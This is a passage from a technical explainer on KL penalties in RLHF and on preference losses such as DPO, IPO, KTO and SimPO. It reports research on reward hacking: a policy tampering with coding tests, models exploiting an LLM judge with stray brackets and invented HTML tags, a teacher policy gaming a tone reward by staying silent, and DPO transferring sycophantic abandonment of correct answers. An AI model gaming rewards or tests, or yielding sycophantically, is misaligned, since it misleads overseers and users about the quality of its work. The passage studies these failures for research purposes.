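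| C | 0.2 | 0.199 | 1 | +0.31 | +0.14 |

B is now twice as likely as under the reference model. The penalty for this is log 2, or 0.69, which is more than B's reward, so its penalized reward is negative. A, the worst answer, gets the largest positive weight because it is far less likely under the policy than under the target.

An answer's penalized reward equals β log Z − β · log (π / π*). This reward is above the soft value if the policy gives the answer less probability than the target does, and below it if the policy gives more. At the optimum, every answer's penalized reward equals the soft value, the property that Cao and colleagues rely on. Near the optimum, the sign of a weight therefore shows whether an answer is above or below its target probability, but little about whether the answer is good.

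### Estimating the KL divergence

A trainer cannot sum the KL divergence over all responses and has to estimate it from samples. With u = π_ref / π for a sampled response or token, *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) lists three common estimates:

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ · (log u)²

k3 = u − log u − 1

Both k1 and k3 average to the true KL divergence, and k2 is close to it when the two models are similar. For the policy in the last table, the averages are 0.335 for k1, 0.313 for k2 and 0.335 for k3. Another advantage of k3 is that it is never negative. GRPO's standard objective, as *fg-expo* (2026) describes it, subtracts k3 for each token, weighted by a fixed β.

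But training uses the gradient of the estimate, and a good estimate of the KL divergence can have the wrong gradient. If the program puts the estimate in the loss and differentiates it with the sampled responses held fixed, the penalty contributes β times one of these terms to each update, with a minus sign:

- k1 gives ∇ log π, which averages to zero, so the penalty does nothing on average.
- k2 gives log (π / π_ref) · ∇ log π, which is the correct penalty for a single choice like the one in the three-answer example.
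- k3 gives (1 − π_ref / π) · ∇ log π, which on average is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two models swapped.

The swapped divergence (forward KL) has a different target. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives it as β · π_ref / (λ − R), where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer gains probability relative to the reference model if its reward exceeds λ − β. The table applies this to the three-answer example, assuming fresh responses and no division by the standard deviation.

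| | β = 1, true penalty | β = 1, k3 in the loss | β = 0.2, true penalty | β = 0.2, k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.031 | 0.117 |
| B | 0.362 | 0.330 | 0.191 | 0.114 |
| C | 0.199 | 0.244 | 0.777 | 0.769 |
| Threshold | 0.312 | 0.409 | 0.590 | 0.826 |

At β = 0.2, the k3 version raises the threshold from 0.590 to 0.826 and leaves A, which scores 0, slightly more likely than B.

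*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares several versions of the penalty by training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics for 150 steps with β = 0.1. Subtracting k1 from the reward gave the best results on mathematics. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, gave the best results on other tasks. Every version with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss alone.

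Trainers often clip the estimated log ratios, which also changes the penalty and adds its own error (*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, 2026). GRPO changes the penalty's relative weight because it divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards but doesn't divide the KL term. On a prompt where the standard deviation is 0.1, a β of 0.04 has the same effect as a β of 0.004 would without the division.

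### Several reference models

A developer can measure drift from more than one model, such as one good at code and another good at conversation. According to *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, a weighted sum of ordinary KL penalties has the same target as a penalty with a single combined reference model. Each answer's probability under the combined model is proportional to the weighted geometric mean of its probabilities under the separate models.

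Suppose a second reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0, and both models have equal weight. With ordinary KL, the combined model gives them 0.41, 0.59 and 0. C, the best answer, can never appear, however high its reward, because the second model gives it zero probability. With forward KL, the combined model is the plain average, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, so an answer can appear if either model gives it a nonzero probability. Forward KL suits a developer who wants to pool what the models can do, while ordinary KL suits one who wants each reference model to be able to exclude answers.

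### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as the result of Bayesian inference, in which evidence updates a prior belief to a posterior one. The reference model is the prior, exp(R / β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior. If no reward is above zero, exp(R / β) lies between 0 and 1, so it can be interpreted as the probability that a response is acceptable.

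Subtracting 1 from every reward puts the three-answer example in this form without changing the target. At β = 1, the acceptance probabilities of A, B and C are 0.37, 0.61 and 1. If someone drew answers from the reference model and kept each one with its acceptance probability, about half would survive, in the target's proportions of 44% A, 36% B and 20% C. At β = 0.2, the acceptance probabilities of A and B fall to 0.007 and 0.08. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a small β makes the reward strong evidence, while a large β lets it change the prior only modestly.

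On this view, the penalty is worth having even if the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues argue that maximizing reward alone trains a language model to produce only the single highest-reward text, so it loses its variety and its usable estimates of uncertainty. They also suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this training. The objective is the same in either description, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

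They also admit that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing β and doesn't explain why, in an earlier experiment, reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. If rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference model, the formula does predict this pattern across the optimal policies for different values of β. The gain in reward is then σ · √(2 · KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. But a training run passes through policies that are not optimal for any β, so the match may be a coincidence.

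### Holding back exploits

A reward model is trained on responses from an early version of the policy, and it becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. The usual reason for the penalty is to limit this movement. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective must score at least as well on it as the reference model does, so its KL divergence from the reference model cannot exceed its gain in reward divided by β, the weight of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the limit is 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms).

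How well the penalty holds back an exploit depends on how rarely the reference model uses it. Suppose the reference model tampers with the tests once in a million attempts at the coding task, where honest answers score 0.4 and tampering scores 1. The target multiplies the odds of tampering by exp(0.6 / β).

| β | Share of exploits in the target |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 14% |
| 0.04 | 77% |
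| 0.03 | 99.8% |

A small change in β is enough to turn a policy that almost never cheats into one that almost always does. The penalty would also hold back an honest solution that was equally rare and scored 1, because the formula contains only the reward and the reference probability. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction.

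*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that show both sides of this trade-off. The researchers trained two Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics. One set of runs used a small language model to judge correctness, and the other used a fixed rule that checked the final answer. They also tried replacing the penalty with gradient regularization, which discourages parameter settings where small changes would sharply alter the reward. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

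| Training | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the models learned to exploit the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model's accuracy collapsed to 1.9%. The KL penalty prevented this collapse. With the fixed rule, which was much harder to exploit, the smaller model did eight points worse with the penalty, and the larger one did about the same. Gradient regularization did best in every column of the results, so a KL penalty may not be the best defence even where one is necessary. However, the theory supporting gradient regularization assumes continuous actions, and language models choose among separate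 tokens.

The penalty also doesn't correct for wrong answers that get the same reward as right ones. Answers with equal rewards get the same factor, exp(R / β), so they keep the proportions they had under the reference model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this on a model that multiplies single digits, which was small enough for them to calculate the probability of every answer. The checker accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer to each problem. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answer made up about 13% of the accepted answers.

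When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty reduced that answer's share to about 2.5%. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on the many problems that rejected a given wrong answer also made it less likely on the one that accepted it. A penalty with β = 0.3 left the share where it had started and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, training at some learning rates made that answer much more common, and staying close to the reference model would then help. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach without the penalty.

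Stopping training early also limits drift from the reference model, and takes less compute than a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites a finding that, at the same KL divergence, runs with an explicit penalty scored higher on the reward model than runs without one, but got no more true reward.

### When reward errors are extreme

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, but their true quality is no better than that model's.

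Suppose that, under the reference model, a reward above t has a probability of 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produced them 1% of the time would raise its average reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the reference model. With rewards above a million, the policy could get the same gain by producing them once in 100,000 responses, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. More extreme errors in the reward can therefore be exploited with a smaller KL divergence. The opposite is true if rewards follow a normal distribution, because extreme rewards are then so rare that the KL divergence needed to reach them grows faster than the gain.

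Suppose the three-answer example also included a nonsense response with a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken reward of 10. At β = 0.2, the soft value, which is the threshold for a good answer, would rise from 0.590 to 7.24. A, B and C would all fall far below it, and the target would produce the nonsense response almost every time. With heavy-tailed rewards, Z is infinite, so no finite reward counts as good.

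Kwa and colleagues also looked for such tails in two open reward models and mostly did not find them. The rewards looked roughly normal, except for an ambiguous result when they fed random tokens to the larger model. A search for high-scoring text also gave little cause for alarm. Using its best result in 1% of responses would have increased the divergence from the reference model by about 13 nats and raised the reward by less than 0.03. However, they could not search every possible text, and future reward sources may behave differently.

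Limiting the range of rewards removes the problem. If the nonsense response scored at most 1, it would hardly move the threshold. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 already has this limit. This remedy suits mathematics better than stock trading, where gains and losses can be huge and a capped reward would not reflect their size. Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making very rare outputs more likely, rules out unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed reward distributions.

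Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and if true quality has no upper bound. Light tails alone are not enough for this result. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice, since text that exploits a reward model tends to be bad.

### When the reference model allows too much

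A reference model that has learned to imitate people does not always behave as they would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weakens the penalty most in unfamiliar situations. A careful predictor cannot rule out behaviour it has no evidence about, so it gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. Reinforcement learning can then steer the model towards those actions.

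The order of the models in the KL divergence matters. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that takes it 1% of the time has zero KL divergence from the reference model and infinite KL divergence from the person.

Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours simple ones. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while keeping a small KL divergence from this predictor. The bound on this divergence depends on how simply a program can describe the event and the goal. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events more complex, which happens extremely slowly.

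To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, was both the student and the reference model. The policy earned a reward between 0 and 1 for the positive tone of each student reply, and an empty reply earned 0.5. The researchers capped the policy's divergence from the reference model at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation of up to 256 tokens, instead of using a penalty.

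The policy learned to stay silent, and it used much of its KL allowance on the first few silent turns. Further silence added little KL divergence, because Mixtral predicted more silence once the pattern was established. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it rated Mixtral's untrained teacher better than the 20-nat policy 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat policy 84.7% of the time. A limit of 10 nats allows the policy to always do what the reference model does in about one in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 behaves like this. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, so the total KL divergence matters more than the average per token.

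The result was bad teaching rather than a disaster. Neither Mixtral nor the training method closely resembles the idealized predictor in the theorem. A tighter limit would have prevented full silence, but it would also have ruled out useful changes. Cohen and colleagues still consider KL divergence a better safeguard than some alternatives, because an action that is impossible under the reference model stays impossible.

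One proposal is to change the reference model instead. The new model would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder would be the probability that the policy asks a person for help. With high probability, a limit on KL divergence from this model is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a model efficiently.

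### Current practice

Developers increasingly drop the penalty when a rule checks the answers. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and explain that removing the penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point. They also cite the Kimi team's 2025 report, which kept the penalty to stabilize training. Ackermann and colleagues consider it risky to remove the penalty when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a language-model judge.

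The penalty also requires memory and computation, since the reference model has to be kept in memory and process every response. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed the penalty when training a model for science and mathematics because the policy and the reference model did not both fit on its two graphics processors.

Some methods use a KL term to limit how far the policy moves in each round of updates, without limiting its total drift. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without one on tasks with a sparse reward that came only at the end. The models were starting from scratch and had no earlier version worth preserving, so the term, with β = 0.04, measured drift from the recent policy that had generated the data. For school mathematics with a pretrained model, the same study used a much weaker penalty of 0.001.

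Training can make a model worse even with the penalty in place. *Where to Look* (2026) tested GRPO on a task in which a model explores a scene to find a target viewpoint. The starting model succeeded 24.8% of the time. Training lowered this to 15.0% with β = 0.05 and to 9.4% with β = 0.01. A much larger β would have prevented the damage, but only by keeping the model close to where it started.

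## Preference pairs and the reference model in DPO

The KL-penalized objective needs a reward for every response, but developers often have only comparisons, in which a person or a model preferred one answer to a prompt, y_w, over another, y_l. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to train the policy directly on these pairs, with no reward model and no sampling during training.

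### From the target to a loss

DPO starts from the target distribution of the KL-penalized objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z

Since preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards, the term β log Z, which is the same for both answers, cancels, and nobody has to compute it. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in place of π*. This gives each answer an implicit reward

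r(y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

and each pair a margin m and a loss:

m = r(y_w) − r(y_l)

loss = −log σ(m)

If there are enough pairs and the raters' choices follow the assumed formula, this loss has the same optimum as the KL-penalized objective. In the three-answer example, such raters would prefer B to A 62% of the time, since σ(0.5) is 0.62. At β = 1, B's probability would end at 0.36, as it does under the KL penalty.

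### What the reference model controls

Differentiating the loss gives the update for one pair:

change in parameters ∝ β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

The preferred answer always gets a positive weight, and the rejected answer gets a negative weight of the same size. The reference model appears only inside m, so it affects the size of the pair's update but not its direction.

| Margin, m | Weighting factor, σ(−m) |
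|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 |

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every pair begins with a margin of 0 and a weighting factor of 0.5. As the policy shifts toward the preferred response relative to the reference model, the factor shrinks and the pair has less effect on the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

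*Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reference model with a combination of two or three. This changes only the weighting factor in the update. The resulting models beat ordinary DPO by an average of 1.2% on general language benchmarks, so the size of an update matters even when its direction is fixed.

If every rater prefers the same answer, no finite margin minimizes the loss. The factor shrinks but never reaches zero, and with enough training the rejected answer can lose nearly all its probability at any β. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, describe a variant called identity preference optimization (IPO) that avoids this. Its loss is

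(log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1 / (2τ))²

With τ = 0.1, IPO trains toward a gap of 5 between the two log ratios. If the gap grows to 7, the weights change sign and training pushes the preferred answer's probability down. So under IPO, the reference model can also affect the direction of the update.

### The other answer as the baseline

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) shows that DPO belongs to a family of losses that compare an answer's implicit reward with a reference point. In DPO, the reference point for the preferred answer is the implicit reward of the rejected one. The baseline changes from pair to pair, so a mediocre answer can count as good in one pair and bad in another.

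The table shows this for answer B, which scores 0.5. Each of the last two columns gives the probabilities after one update on one pair, starting from the original policy, with β and the learning rate both set to 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | After "B preferred to A" | After "C preferred to B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.634 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.516 | 0.192 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.174 |

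A, the worst answer, becomes more likely in the last column because that pair contains no information about it. If a batch contained both pairs, their effects on B would cancel.

Like DPO, RLOO with a group of two would give the better answer a positive weight and the worse one a negative weight, but its weights would grow with the difference in reward. A preference label records only which answer won, so at the start of training DPO gives a pair the same weight whether the winner was slightly better or much better.

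### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

Because the baseline is the other answer, a preferred answer does not have to be good by any outside standard. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple experiment that measured a response's quality by its number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced 5.9 headings on average. They trained it on answers with only two or three, using either DPO or supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model imitate the answers it sees.

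| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

Imitation trained the model to write about three headings. DPO, using pairs that favored three headings over two, made it keep adding headings until nearly every word was one, because the pairs didn't show how many were too many.

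The effect also appeared with ordinary measures of quality. Geng and colleagues started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They trained it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 57.5, to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, which averaged 45.8. This raised Tülu's average to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, with answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. Even training Tülu to prefer the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a still smaller model raised its average to 59.3.

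They also analysed a simple classifier mathematically. Both weak teachers are partly wrong, but the stronger one is right more often, so subtracting the weaker teacher's signal from the stronger one's leaves a signal that moves the student towards the truth. With many dimensions, the teachers' remaining errors are mostly unrelated to the student's, but the student can still start fitting the teachers' errors if training goes on too long.

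The difference in quality between the two answers in a pair predicted Tülu's gains well up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. But Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. All these answers were much better than Tülu's own, and the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu learned to avoid good behaviour.

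DPO also transfers differences that nobody intended to teach. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, describes a training recipe that includes DPO. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the family's 7-billion-parameter version. In many of its preference pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. They found that when a user objected to a correct answer, the larger Qwen model abandoned it 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

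DPO raised the Olmo model's rate of this behaviour from 12% to 32%, although the researchers found no examples of it in the training data. Training on the Qwen pairs alone gave 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. Imitating the preferred answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that the model learned mostly from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

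*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also describes DPO on such pairs, using answers from the same two Qwen models. DPO lowered benchmark accuracy at first, and the developers fixed this by switching off a mechanism that balances work between parts of the network.

### Choosing the direction from the model's quality

The label "preferred" does not show whether the policy should produce an answer more often. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give the example of a pair whose answers rate 8 and 6 out of 10, used to train a model that usually manages 9. Making the 8 more likely could make that model worse. They propose two losses, one for each situation:

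APO-zero: −σ(r(y_w)) + σ(r(y_l))

APO-down: σ(r(y_w)) − σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

APO-zero always raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. When both implicit rewards are 0, their weights are +0.25 and −0.25, times β. APO-down starts with weights of 0 on the preferred answer and −0.25 on the rejected one. Once the rejected answer's implicit reward has fallen to −1, the weights are about −0.05 and −0.20, so both answers lose probability, but the rejected one loses more. The developer chooses between the losses by judging whether the model's own answers are already better than the preferred ones.

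D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs. The table shows the change in the model's score on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers. Changes are in percentage points, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

| Source of the preferred answers | Imitation | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | −1.63 | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| The model itself, chosen by a judge | −0.91 | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
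| The model's answers, revised by GPT-4 Turbo | −0.91 | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| New answers by GPT-4 Turbo | +0.49 | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

The first and third rows fit the theory, since APO-down did best when the preferred answers were mostly weaker than the model's and APO-zero did best when they were better. A second version of the test gave the same winners in the first three rows, although most scores there were several points higher. For the model's own answers, APO-zero had the best single checkpoint but APO-down had the better average.

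The last row shows that higher-quality preferred answers are not enough. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them from scratch, so they differed from the rejected answers in many ways unrelated to quality. The revisions in the third row kept most of the original text and changed what needed improvement.

### When the preferred answer loses probability

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked the implicit rewards during training. DPO behaved like APO-zero at first and then like APO-down, lowering the rewards for both answers. DPO's loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

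Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. An answer can then have a positive weight in the update and still become less likely. In the three-answer example, an update on a single pair always makes the preferred answer more likely, because each answer has its own parameter. Displacement on a single pair can occur only when answers share parameters.

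Suppose a model answers "No" with probability 0.8, and "Never" and "Yes" with probability 0.1 each. Training can only shift its answers along a scale from negative to affirmative, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" therefore moves it towards the affirmative end. A shift of one unit in that direction multiplies each word's probability by e raised to the word's position, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

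| Answer | Position | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| No | −1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Never | −2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

"No" is now about 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, so the loss has fallen. Most of the lost probability has gone to "Yes".

Razin and colleagues also saw the preferred answer lose probability in real models. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", using a single prompt in each run. Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

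Their theory predicts more displacement when the model represents the two answers similarly. To measure this, they add up the model's internal vectors over all positions in each answer, giving h_w and h_l, and compute

CHES = h_w · h_l − ‖h_w‖²

A higher score means greater similarity. On two preference datasets, training on subsets with higher scores lowered the preferred answers' probability more, while training on subsets with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so GPT-4 Turbo's revisions are not necessarily a problem just because they leave much of the text unchanged.

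The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers also prevented it but raised refusal rates less.

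*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists 11 papers that report displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to DPO's tendency to harm mathematical reasoning, where only a few responses are correct, so lost probability can easily go to wrong ones. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the fall in the preferred answers' likelihood to a few outlier tokens and reports that adding a penalty to DPO kept that likelihood roughly steady.

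A preferred answer's likelihood does not always fall below its starting point. *ACPO* (2026) reports that, in training on images and text, the implicit reward of preferred answers rose and then fell to about +2, while that of rejected answers fell to −25. A reward of +2 means the preferred answers were still more likely than under the reference model. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may often be benign in that setting.

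### When the reference model outweighs the majority

Raters often disagree. Suppose a share p of them prefers answer a to answer b, and the rest prefer b. The average loss is

−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

where m is now the implicit reward of a minus that of b. The loss is smallest when σ(m) = p, which means

π(a | x) / π(b | x) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x)

The first factor comes from the raters and the second from the reference model. If 60% of raters prefer a and β is 0.1, the first factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model favours b by more than 58 to 1, DPO's optimal policy still favours b. Ethayarajh and colleagues state this condition as a theorem. The table shows how strongly the reference model must favour b to outweigh the majority.

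| Share preferring a | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 75% | 59,049 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Odds as high as 58 to 1 are common for long texts. For two answers of 300 tokens each, an average difference of 0.014 in log-probability per token is enough to produce them.

If the reference model makes b 100 times as likely as a and these are the only two answers, a 60% majority for a at β = 0.1 still raises a's probability from 1% to 37%. Answer a then counts as good relative to the reference model but remains less likely than b. This follows from the KL penalty, under which the reference model acts as a prior and a 60% majority is weak evidence. Whether the result is a fault depends on how far the developer trusts the reference model.

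Ethayarajh and colleagues contrast this with KTO, which always raises a relative to b in the two-answer case if gains and losses have equal weight. But they compare the direction of KTO's updates with the endpoint of DPO's. DPO's average update also favours a at the start, when m is 0, but DPO stops raising a relative to b once σ(m) reaches p.

Even if all raters prefer response a to response b, the trained model can keep the reference model's ranking of b above a. For the trained model to give a the higher probability, the margin must exceed β times the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of b. With β = 0.1 and a gap of 20, the margin must exceed 2, where the weighting factor is 0.12. With a gap of 50, it must exceed 5, where the factor is 0.007. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the corresponding result for the loss, and finds that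 the pairs a trained model ranks correctly tend to be those the reference model already ranked correctly.

Values of β are not always comparable between systems. *Olmo 3* uses a β of 5 but divides each log ratio by the answer's length. For two answers of 1,000 tokens each, this is the same as ordinary DPO with β = 0.005. The reference model would then outweigh a 60% majority only if it favored the other answer by a log-probability gap of more than 81, or about 0.08 per token.

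### Losses without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that DPO gave the preferred answer the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of its training pairs. Their method, SimPO, drops the reference model and compares these averages directly:

loss = −log σ((β / |y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is a fixed target margin. Without the division by length, training favoured longer but worse answers.

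Removing the reference model changes which pairs get the most weight in training. In DPO, the factor that scales each pair's gradient starts at 0.5 for every pair. In SimPO, it depends from the start on how the policy already ranks the pair. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the factor is 0.80 if the preferred answer's log-probability averages −1.2 per token and the rejected answer's averages −1.0. It falls to 0.50 if those averages are −0.8 and −1.3. When raters disagree, SimPO's optimum always gives the higher average log-probability to the answer most of them prefer, because there is no reference model to outweigh their preference.

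*ORPO* (2024) introduces another such loss, which combines imitation of the preferred answer with a comparison of odds. With q(y) as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, Meng and colleagues write it as

loss = −log q(y_w) − λ · log σ(log [q(y_w) / (1 − q(y_w))] − log [q(y_l) / (1 − q(y_l))])

The first term in ORPO's loss raises the probability of the preferred answer regardless of the rejected answer, and DPO has no such term. The term helps when the preferred answer is worth imitating, but it makes pairs in which both answers are weak less useful.

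Meng and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length.

| Training | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |

The advantage was smaller on other tests. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions, the instruct model scored 21.0 with SimPO, 20.8 with ORPO and 16.3 with DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a different Mistral-based model and found that ORPO lowered its score on school mathematics from 39.0 to 36.5, while DPO raised it to 40.0.

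SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss limits how far the policy drifts. Meng and colleagues still measured a low KL divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models. SimPO doesn't prevent displacement either, because its loss, like DPO's, depends only on a gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Afanasyev and Iov's method, SLIME, adds an imitation term for the preferred answer and a penalty that keeps the rejected answer's tokens from becoming too unlikely. It also stops pushing the two answers apart once the gap in log-probability reaches 1.5. In their tests on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, SLIME outperformed both DPO and SimPO.

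## The prospect-theory reference point in KTO

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt because each is the baseline for the other. Users more often leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. KTO trains on these single labels and replaces the missing second answer with a reference point, an idea taken from research on how people feel about winning and losing money.

### Gains and losses in prospect theory

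Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992, describes how people choose between uncertain outcomes. Its central idea is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as what they expected or already had. A $300 bonus feels like a $200 loss to someone who expected $500, but like a $200 gain to someone who expected $100.

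The theory also includes diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further dollar matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point, and loss aversion, which means that a loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the 1992 formula for the prospect value function as

v(z) = (z − z0)^α if z ≥ z0

v(z) = −λ · (z0 − z)^α if z < z0

Here z is the outcome and z0 is the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what guaranteed sum they would accept in place of a gamble, and found median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ.

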